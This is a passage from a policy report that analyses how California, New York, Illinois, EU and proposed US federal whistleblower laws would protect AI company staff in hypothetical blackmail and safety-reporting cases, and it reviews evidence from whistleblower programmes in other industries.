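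Even if Ruth is covered, she would need reason to believe that the analyst's theft could lead to one of those three disasters. LawAI also notes that the law doesn't separately protect warnings that a critical safety incident might happen, so an employee who warns that the weights might be stolen is less protected than one who reports afterwards that the company failed to disclose the theft. Ruth would do better to rely on section 1102.5 and report the blackmail as a crime.

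Covered employees can also report these dangers through the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the board. Because of the board updates, a manager who wants to bury a report can no longer be sure that nobody above him will see it.

### Is the protection illusory?

The first argument for calling SB 53's protection illusory is that the penalty for retaliation is small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. A company just over the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes.

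According to LawAI, the law's threshold for harm is also far higher than any other state's, and an employee who expects 49 deaths could fall outside the law. Someone deciding whether to speak would have to estimate how many people a new technology might kill in a single incident by one of three routes. Most careful people would hesitate to make that estimate, and a company's lawyers would attack it. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators.

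An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports honestly on weak evidence and the company discovers who she is, she may have no claim under this part of the law, even if she used the channel correctly.

It is also unclear what would happen to her report. LawAI doubts that California's attorney general has a mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. The state's emergency services office receives the companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make the companies change anything.

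However, a lawsuit is a bigger threat to an employer than the fine. A whistleblower can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, and a suit from a senior engineer could cost far more than $10,000. Section 1102.5 still applies to everything it covered before. Reports of misleading safety statements are probably more common and easier to prove than reports of looming catastrophe, and SB 53 makes many of them reports of illegal conduct.

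"Illusory" therefore seems a fair description of the catastrophic-risk clause for most staff, but not of the law as a whole. The law is most useful to people like Owen, who can compare what the company published with what it knew. It would have done much less for an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July attack on Hugging Face, because the company had not yet broken a law and few people would have predicted $1 billion of damage.

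### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, seems to leave whistleblower protection to the state's general labour law. That law still protects reports of danger, can apply even when only one person is at risk, and covers many independent contractors. Once the RAISE Act is in force, a report that a company has breached it should also be protected, as a report of illegal conduct.

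Staff in Illinois can likewise use a general whistleblower law, regardless of what SB 315, the state's new law for large AI developers, adds. LawAI describes the general law as protecting any employee who believes in good faith that something the employer is doing poses a substantial and specific danger. Both states' general laws are better than SB 53 for most safety warnings. Neither fits Ruth's case well, because the danger comes from the analyst rather than her employer.

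The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety and data protection. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of the report, which would help couples who both work in AI. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act adds breaches of that Act to the list. Under the Act's timetable, Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026.

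The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and lets the Office reply. For roughly the first eight months, however, the EU whistleblower directive protected people who used the tool to report a breach of the AI Act only if the breach also fell under another EU law listed in the directive.

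The directive does not cover blackmail itself, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them adequately. If Ruth worked in Paris and could copy the weights without anyone stopping her, she might have reasonable grounds to report a breach of that duty and could mention the analyst as evidence. The process would be too slow for her, since a company has seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months to say what it has done about it. If she worked in San Francisco, she could perhaps still use the AI Office's tool, but European law probably wouldn't stop her employer from dismissing her.

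European law also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. None of the American laws or bills discussed here does this. Gitau and colleagues would like the federal bill to include a similar rule, with an exception for classified information.

### Would the federal bill cover Ruth?

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability concerns theft, so it seems to fit Ruth's case.

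The bill defines a security vulnerability as "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, read this as covering weaknesses that might let outsiders steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. They are probably right about weights. The thief can be domestic, no theft needs to have happened, and Ruth needs only a reasonable belief that the weakness exists.

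But a threat may not count as a "failure or lapse in security". If Ruth reports only that a man is blackmailing her and that she has refused to help him, the company could answer that its security worked because she refused. She would be better protected if she reported that one engineer acting alone can copy the weights and that someone is trying to exploit this. A frightened person is unlikely to think of this distinction, and Congress could make it unnecessary by adding attempts to bribe or coerce insiders to the definition.

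Two other limits in the definition matter for theft. It covers only technology at or above the state of the art at the time, so a report about last year's model might not qualify. The technology must also be an "artificial system" with a certain level of performance, complexity or autonomy. A training technique in a researcher's notes has no performance of its own, so Bullock and Arnold may be too optimistic about algorithmic secrets.

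The bill would let people report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. Ruth could therefore go straight to the security team. Someone who suffers retaliation could use the 180-day route to federal court that Wilson and colleagues proposed, and have a jury hear the case. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the case into arbitration first.

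Owen would have a good claim under the bill, but he would have to show both a danger and a failure to respond to it appropriately. His company could point to almost any response as good enough. Gitau and colleagues object to the second requirement, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They would delete it and leave only the danger, the standard that has protected federal employees for decades. They also note that the bill protects people who report wrongdoing but doesn't expressly protect those who simply refuse an illegal order.

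Another difficulty is that the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. The 2016 immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies to reports of suspected lawbreaking, but the bill also covers dangers that break no law. If Owen gave a regulator confidential records of such a danger, his employer might argue that his report was unlawful because it misused a trade secret. A court might well reject that argument, given the bill's purpose, but adding one sentence to extend the immunity to every report the bill covers would settle the question.

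The original bill may not protect contractors who are paid through an agency. It already names independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version of the proposal with extending protection to them. But it defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work that the person provides to them. Marta works for the AI company but the agency pays her, so the company could argue that it is not her employer.

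Gitau and colleagues identify the same gap for outside evaluators, who often test a developer's models as unpaid partners. Congress left a similar gap in 2002 when it protected whistleblowers at listed companies. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010.

The bill also overlooks the threat of losing the right to stay in the country, which many staff at AI companies would take very seriously. People on work visas usually need their employer's sponsorship to stay, so dismissal could force them and their families to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation, and letting the person stay and work for up to two years at a time while the complaint is pending. This would weaken the threat when it is made, whereas a court victory could come years later,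 after the person had already left.

### Where the federal proposals stand

Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a matching one in the House. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

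In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But on 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill, citing military action against Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its version eight days later. That version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but only within the Defense Department.

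By mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final defence bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. It is unclear whether the whistleblower amendment is still under discussion. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Half the whistleblower bill's Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change of control need not hurt it, but it won't necessarily be a priority.

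The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June. It includes whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues seem to rate below those in Grassley's bill. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the draft would also override, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. States could still pass generally applicable laws and regulate models after release, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

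Such an override could harm whistleblowers without changing whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 is a general law and would presumably survive. But Owen needs a breach to report, and his best candidate is a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements. If federal law cancelled that ban without a similar replacement, he would lose most of section 1102.5's protection.

Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed what she calls floor preemption, under which state laws stronger than the federal one would stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is stronger. The answer could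 matter a lot to whistleblowers, because an employee who is unsure whether a state duty still exists can't be sure that reporting a breach of it is safe. A December 2025 executive order had already directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but it did not itself repeal any.

### Four people under five laws

The table assumes that each person works where the law applies and reports to a recipient the law covers. It describes the federal bill as introduced in 2025.

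| Law | Ruth, blackmailed for the weights | Owen, told to hide a failed test or lose his shares | Marta, a contractor who sees a colleague threatened | Colin, blackmailed over his own past breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Probably, since blackmail is a crime | Yes, if the omission broke a law such as SB 53 | Probably not, unless a court treats her as an employee | Probably, for reporting the blackmail |
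| SB 53's catastrophic-risk clause | Doubtful, since she must link the theft to a listed disaster | Yes, if the test points to such a risk and his job is covered | No, because it excludes contractors | No, because users' records pose no such risk |
| New York and Illinois general laws | Doubtful, because the threat is not the employer's conduct | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific | Doubtful, for the same reason as Ruth | Doubtful, for the same reason as Ruth |
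| EU directive | Perhaps, if she reports poor security for a powerful model | Probably, if the omission breaches the AI Act | Perhaps, if the threat exposes poor security; agency staff count | Probably, for reporting a threat to users' data |
| Federal bill | Probably, if she describes a weakness in security | Probably, but he must also show a poor response | Doubtful, because the agency pays her | Perhaps, if the other engineer is breaking federal law |

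Owen does best overall because legislatures wrote these laws with people like him in mind. A "yes" in his column means that he could win a case about his job, but it is less certain that he would recover his shares, for reasons that apply to all these laws.

Marta's results are the most worrying for security. She has no conflict of interest, no secret and no reason to delay, and she may be the only person who knows about the threat apart from the colleague who is too frightened to mention it. A company could fix this without waiting for new legislation by promising in its contract with the agency not to end anyone's placement because of a report.

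### Why protection from retaliation is not immunity

The answers for Ruth and Colin concern only their reporting, since none of these laws removes liability for what they did earlier. Under the EU directive's explicit terms, ordinary law still governs any liability for acts that were not needed to reveal the breach.

A federal appeals court made the same distinction in 2016. A railway worker reported an injury, and the company dismissed him after the investigation that followed found evidence that he had taken wooden sleepers from its property. He won in the trial court, which held that his report had contributed to the dismissal by starting the investigation. The appeals court overturned this decision because the report had only led to the discovery of the alleged theft. The railway law uses the same test of causation as the federal AI bill, so Colin could expect a similar result.

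Ruth can demand equal treatment. If her company usually gives people a warning for sending out a minor document, dismissing her would look like punishment for the report, and the rules of proof would help her. If it usually dismisses them, she has no claim. In the earlier worked example, confessing and then losing her job does her 126 units of harm, while complying does her 88.8. A ban on retaliation does not change either number, so with that ban alone she would still copy the weights.

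Two federal laws go slightly further. The 2016 immunity for trade secrets protects people who disclose a secret in a way that might otherwise be illegal, but only if they disclose it to an official or a lawyer. It would cover Ruth if she showed the planning document to the FBI, but not for the email in which she sent it to the analyst.

The other law makes it a crime, with up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. It applies to anyone, so in principle it binds the analyst as well as the company. It may not deter him, though, because he may already be risking prison for trying to steal trade secrets, and he is using a false name and doesn't expect to face trial. Gitau and colleagues note that the law does not cover reports to Congress.

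Neither law prevents a prosecutor from using what Ruth says about herself. Gitau and colleagues suggest amendments to the federal bill in five areas, from visas to fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. None of the amendments would make it safer for someone to report a blackmailer when the report includes her own mistake.

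## What whistleblower programmes have achieved in other industries

SB 53 is less than a year old and Congress has not passed the federal bill, so it is too early to measure what AI whistleblower laws achieve. Other industries have had protected reporting for much longer. Their record offers fairly encouraging evidence that people report more when they have less to lose, but what happens to them afterwards is discouraging.

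### What insiders find

Tips first revealed 39.1% of the frauds covered in the 2016 *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse*, compared with 16.5% for internal audit and 13.4% for management review. The report is published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its numbers match a claim often made by supporters of whistleblower protection, that it uncovers 40% of fraud while internal audits uncover only 16.5%. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses these figures to argue for stronger laws for AI staff, and takes them from a law review article that relied on a newspaper story.

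The claim changed as people repeated it. ACFE had counted all tips, but the law review article described them as tips from employees. Ganz and Koch then credited them to whistleblower protection, although customers who complain about false invoices don't need job protection.

ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest edition, covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43% of them and internal audit 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, while 14% were anonymous. Tips known to come from employees therefore revealed about 24% of the frauds (55% of 43%). That is well below 40% but more than internal audit found, and some of the anonymous tips presumably came from employees too.

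Even the 24% figure covers only detected frauds. If 1,000 frauds take place and companies detect 100 of them, 24 through employees' tips, then employees have revealed only 2.4% of all frauds. Nobody knows the real total, but Sussek, in a University of Chicago thesis, argues that auditors, regulators and investors probably uncover only a small share of misconduct.

ACFE also found that organisations with a hotline for reporting fraud lost less to it. Their median loss was $100,000 and the fraud lasted 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months at organisations without one. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the hotline, because companies that have one probably have better accountants as well. ACFE made the same comparison for 18 controls, from codes of conduct to surprise audits, and every one was associated with lower losses and faster detection.

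However, tips may come too late to protect an AI company's model weights. The median fraud exposed by a tip had already lasted 12 months, compared with six months for frauds found through surveillance or monitoring. Such a delay is more serious for stolen weights than for false expense claims, because the company can't get the weights back.

The other result is that only 1% of the frauds came to light through a confession, which is a bad sign for hopes that people like Ruth will come forward. But Ruth has a much stronger reason to confess than most fraudsters do, if her company gives her a safe way to do it. Most fraudsters are making money and have no blackmailer to escape, and probably few of their employers had promised to be lenient.

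### Whether protection brings more reports

Some of the best evidence on this comes from unemployment benefits. Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied what happened when US unemployment benefits rose sharply. Higher benefits reduce the harm dismissal does, without giving anyone new legal rights or making dismissal less likely. That harm also determines how much leverage Owen's manager has.

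After benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also increased, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were about real hazards. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely because employee relations, internal controls and monitoring were weak. Fear of retaliation had probably kept employees from complaining earlier, since a general increase in willingness to complain should have raised complaints at well-run firms too.

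The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI companies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. That is roughly $10,700 a week, while unemployment benefits are usually a few hundred dollars. A law would have to replace these engineers' salaries and shares to make dismissal noticeably less frightening. But many of them have savings and could find another job quickly, so they may fear losing a year's pay less than a factory worker fears losing a month's. The answers to the Movchan poll suggest that this reasoning doesn't extend to equity.

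Ruth would get even less from unemployment benefits, because US states commonly refuse them to people dismissed for misconduct.

Besides fearing retaliation, people may keep quiet because they expect nothing to come of a report. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) points out that employees often don't know a regulator has a whistleblowing programme, or doubt that it will investigate. The doubt is sometimes justified. Critics accused Wirecard, a German payments company that later collapsed, of accounting fraud in 2008, 2015 and 2016. Each time, the company alleged market manipulation and the financial regulator investigated the critics. Protecting an employee's job does little to encourage her to report if she expects the regulator to ignore her or investigate her.

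Experiments can separate these motives more clearly, though participants have less at stake. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel told about 2,000 employees about a fraud in which a construction company overcharged the government and delivered too little, putting the public at some risk. They asked the employees what they and others would do under different legal rules. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a duty to report could be enough, and offering money could even be counterproductive. Money mattered more when the misconduct seemed minor.

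These are predictions about behaviour, and most people probably expect to be braver than they would be. Still, the result suggests that an AI company should consider requiring staff to report blackmail, as the US government does with clearance holders, before it considers paying them to. A duty also lets a frightened employee tell herself and others that she had no choice. But it only works alongside a promise of leniency, because otherwise Ruth would be breaking a second rule by staying silent and would have even more to hide.

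Niklas Wallmeier's review of experiments, cited in Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), found that financial rewards make people more likely to report. It found conflicting evidence on whether rewards weaken people's moral reasons for reporting.

Making reports safer or more profitable can also encourage false ones. False accusations slightly distorted the results of Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory game, and Bigus and Momsen (2023) warn in *Whistleblowing*, a survey of theory and evidence, that rewards may have unwanted side effects. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed. If a regulator punishes innocent companies often enough, companies have less reason to obey the law, since they may be fined anyway. If it throws out nearly all the false reports, the main drawback is the time it takes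 to read them.

This seems right for companies, which can usually survive an investigation. It is less reassuring for an individual engineer, who may lose her access and her colleagues' trust while security staff look into a false claim that she is helping a spy.

### Whether misconduct falls

More complaints don't necessarily mean less misconduct. In Heese and Perez-Cavazos's study, recorded violations went up, presumably because inspectors found hazards that already existed. To find out whether protection deters misconduct, researchers have to look at what happens later.

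*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyses nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells telephone and web reporting systems. Stubben and Welch counted a system as more active when more employees used it, when reports contained more information, and when managers followed up more often.

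According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, which describes an earlier version of the study, companies that used their internal whistleblowing systems one standard deviation more had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in total settlements. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one whose system is more active than five in six others, so the effects are modest for a large difference in use.

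Stubben and Welch found that companies with busier hotlines faced fewer lawsuits, although one might expect more reports to mean more wrongdoing. This supports Chassang and Padró i Miquel's warning that an absence of complaints proves very little.

It is less clear that active reporting systems cause the improvement, because a company where staff trust their managers will probably get more internal reports and fewer lawsuits whatever software it buys. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of misconduct. A company that hears about a problem early can fix it, but it can also use the time to prepare its defence or persuade the employee to stay quiet.

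IZA World of Labor, a series of research summaries, includes a drop in reports to the authorities and the media among the benefits to firms of internal reporting. If Owen's company investigates the omitted test and publishes it, everyone gains, and he has no reason to go to a regulator. But the company might record the same benefit if it wears him down until he gives up. Studies that count lawsuits don't distinguish between these outcomes.

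*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* studies the opposite case, in which fear of immigration enforcement deters workers from complaining, and concludes that this makes workplaces less safe. The finding is useful because it concerns the hazards themselves, not the number of violations inspectors record. It also gives some support to the proposals to protect AI staff on work visas, although an engineer with a visa and a lawyer is in a much stronger position than a worker who fears deportation.

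### Rewards under US securities law

AI proposals most often copy the SEC's whistleblower programme. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. Beri and Baker report that the programme had recovered more than $4 billion in penalties by 2023.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records about 27,000 tips and $60 million in awards. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that awards rose to more than $158 million in 2026. The table also includes tip and enforcement figures from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) and Beri and Baker's figure for tips in 2024.

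| Fiscal year | Tips | People who received awards | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 25,000 | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | 348 |

The number of tips the SEC receives is a poor measure of how many people have useful information. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding theirs, tips rose from fewer than 11,000 in 2024 to about 15,000 in 2025. Yet by 2026 the SEC was bringing 40% fewer cases than in 2024. The agency evidently has plenty of tips, but its use of them depends on its staff and political leadership. A new AI whistleblower office would face the same constraint.

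A person who sends a tip is also unlikely to receive an award. In 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people and issued final refusals to 275, so about 15% of those who received a final decision got an award. One successful whistleblower received no payment at the time because the SEC had collected nothing from the wrongdoer. Based on the recent figures, Smoak thinks the SEC may have become less generous, although awards more than doubled in 2026.

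The SEC's programme is fairly good evidence that money and protection bring in usable information, but weak evidence about how much wrongdoing they prevent. Penalties can rise because the SEC catches more fraud or because there is more to catch, and they can fall because companies behave better or because the SEC pursues fraud less actively.

The SEC has some experience with people who report misconduct they took part in. In 2025 it reduced four awards because the whistleblower had participated in the wrongdoing or profited from it, and eight because the whistleblower had waited too long to report. Reducing awards according to culpability is more sensible than refusing them to everyone culpable, because those people often know the most. But a reduced award does not provide immunity, and Ruth needs assurance that she will keep her job more than she needs money.

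The reward programme would rarely apply to AI safety concerns because it covers only violations of securities law. Owen could perhaps claim a reward if his company had misled investors about the failed test. In March, Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) counted only one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. More generally, *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, a law review article, argues that whistleblower protection is strongest when employees help shareholders, for example by reporting securities fraud or embezzlement.

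### What happens to people who report

Few formal complaints end in a finding of retaliation, as GAO's figures showed, and even a clear victory can take years. In October 2024, OSHA announced that a federal judge had ordered the railway company CSX to reinstate two employees and pay them $453,000. CSX had dismissed them after they raised safety concerns in 2017.

Most people would have found other work within seven years, and the payment was less than one Anthropic engineer earns in a year, according to Ganz and Koch's figures. A lawsuit also can't do much about the milder harms Sussek describes, such as shunning, verbal abuse and poor performance reviews.

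Beri and Baker give a fuller picture of what whistleblowers go through, based on 30 cases chosen randomly from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They recorded 58 pieces of information about each case, spending 90 to 180 minutes on most and relying on interviews and established news outlets where they could.

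The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties with a good job in a large organisation. At least half had a postgraduate degree. Almost all were insiders, and about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing, followed by safety violations. In the table, the lower number in each range assumes that unclear cases lacked the feature, and the higher number assumes that they had it.

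| Feature | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| Took part in the wrongdoing | 20–33% |
| Had a moral motive | at least 87% |
| Had a grudge | at least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Had their career harmed | 43–57% |
| Had their career helped | 17–30% |

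Half of the whistleblowers reported internally first and half externally, but at least 83% eventually reported externally. Only four sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Beri and Baker suspect that many of the others were too distressed to think clearly about protecting themselves. In another study they cite, 13 of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry reported health problems caused by stress, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

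Beri and Baker acknowledge that a sample of famous cases is biased. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, which probably explains most of the low figure for anonymity. The effect on the retaliation rate is harder to guess. Journalists like stories about persecuted employees, which may inflate the rate, but people who gave up after an early threat never appear on such lists. With only 30 cases, chance alone could also move the retaliation figure by about 18 percentage points in either direction. The cases suggest that retaliation against prominent whistleblowers is common, but the figure isn't an estimate of what would happen to Owen.

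The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it misses anyone whom a threat silenced, much as Herbig's espionage database misses anyone who refused a coercer. Neither dataset can show how often threats work, and combining them wouldn't help because the two groups faced different threats.

The death threats are the closest the study comes to measuring coercion. Three of the four people known to have received them worked for private companies, including General Electric's aircraft engine business and a Swiss bank. Beri and Baker count these threats as retaliation and do not separate threats meant to silence someone from threats made in revenge. Future studies could usefully record that distinction, since only the first kind is coercion.

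### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker use the cases to design a government office that would receive reports about AI companies. They make ten recommendations:

- pay whistleblowers a large share of any sanction
- set sanctions high enough that breaking the law doesn't pay
- forbid retaliation, ideally with officials enforcing the ban before anyone complains
- offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence
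- accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform
- protect whistleblowers' identities with good cybersecurity
- give the office enough staff and money to process reports well
- publicise it through press releases and mandatory training
- build trust by showing that the office is effective, for example with endorsements from officials and industry leaders
- provide advice for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

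The recommendation on witness protection is the most relevant to coercion by outsiders. Witness protection could help victims like those in the Microsoft case, whom criminals threatened at home, if the office also accepted reports about outsiders. As designed, the office would mainly receive reports about companies that break AI rules, and Ruth might not know whether she was allowed to use it.

The list also leaves out immunity for self-disclosure, even though between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. Some would presumably have spoken sooner if promised immunity, but the sample can't confirm this because it has no comparison group of accomplices who stayed silent.

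At least 40% of the whistleblowers doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 47% faced social pressure to keep quiet. A ban on retaliation addresses neither problem, so the advice service may be more valuable than it looks. An experienced adviser could tell Owen whether the regulator had acted on similar reports, or tell Ruth that the analyst's story is a common trick.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

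The detection figures probably overstate how well tips work in small teams. In ACFE's 2016 survey, tips revealed 43.5% of frauds at organisations with at least 100 employees but only 29.6% at smaller ones. ACFE suggests that missing controls explain the gap, since about 74% of the larger organisations had a hotline and 26% of the smaller ones did. Another likely reason is that everyone in a small organisation can guess who reported. The leading AI companies are in the larger category, but people in a group like Owen's, with three testers, could still guess who had used a company-wide hotline.

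AI staff may also see dangers that auditors would miss. Ganz and Koch argue that few outsiders understand the technology or the culture of these companies, so insiders have a greater advantage over regulators than they do in finance. This is plausible, though outside evaluators now understand the models quite well. They know much less about what managers decided and why, or which results the company chose not to publish.

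Rewards are the hardest part of these programmes to transfer to AI. Fraud usually has a victim and a loss and leads to a fine, and the whistleblower can receive a percentage of it. If a company lawfully releases a dangerous model, there is no fine to share. Even where a law applies, the sums may be too small. SB 53 has no reward scheme, but if it paid 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million, an Anthropic engineer on median pay would receive about six and a half months' earnings for a report that might end her career. To replace five years of her pay, a 30% reward would need a penalty of about $9.3 million, and a 10% reward would need almost $28 million.

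Fines that grow with the size of the company could solve this. Ganz and Koch recommend them for retaliation, and say that revenue in the AI industry often exceeds $5 billion a year. If fines for safety breaches worked the same way, a fine of 1% of $5 billion would be $50 million, and a whistleblower could receive between $5 million and $15 million.

Such rewards would also attract blackmailers. In Leppamaki's model, a blackmailer can charge more for silence when somebody else will pay for the secret. With δ at 0.9, as before, a colleague who could collect $5 million by reporting a breach would demand about $556,000 a month to keep quiet. Hardly any engineer could pay that, so the colleague would report the breach, as intended. But a founder with billions of dollars in shares could pay. The programme would need to refuse rewards to anyone who had first tried to sell their silence, and investigators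 would need a way to detect such attempts.

Financial rewards may be less necessary in AI than in finance, because people who think a model could kill someone already have a strong moral reason to speak. Feldman and Lobel's results and the motives in Beri and Baker's cases suggest this. Fear and doubt would then be the main obstacles, which makes it more important to protect employees' shares, cover dangers that break no law and ensure that someone competent reads the reports. The law should also state that it covers reports made as part of someone's job. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer could otherwise argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was unprotected because she was only doing her job.

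The evidence supports helping Owen much more directly than helping Ruth. The employees Heese and Perez-Cavazos studied were reporting hazards at their own companies, and the SEC pays people for information about companies that broke the law. The principle that people speak up more when they have less to lose should apply to Ruth as well. But regulators have no fines to collect from a stranger using a false name, and higher unemployment benefits don't protect someone from the consequences of leaking a document. None of these studies measured whether protection made anyone harder to blackmail.

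A company would find it difficult to test directly whether promising leniency makes staff less likely to give in to threats. Suppose it has 2,000 staff, 1% of them are threatened each year, and four of those 20 people give in. If a promise of leniency cut that number to two, it would be a large improvement, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The company also wouldn't know about most of the people who gave in. A reliable test would need many years of data from several companies, which would rather not discuss these incidents.

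A company could more easily measure the steps that have to come first. It could ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they know what is supposed to happen if they report a threat, and whether they believe it would. It could also send a few of them a fake approach from a friendly stranger, much as security teams send fake phishing emails, and count how many report it and how quickly. This would not reproduce the fear of someone with something to hide, and staff might resent it. But it would test whether staff report an approach at the stage when Ruth had only accepted an hour's paid conversation and had not yet sent the document she later needed to hide.
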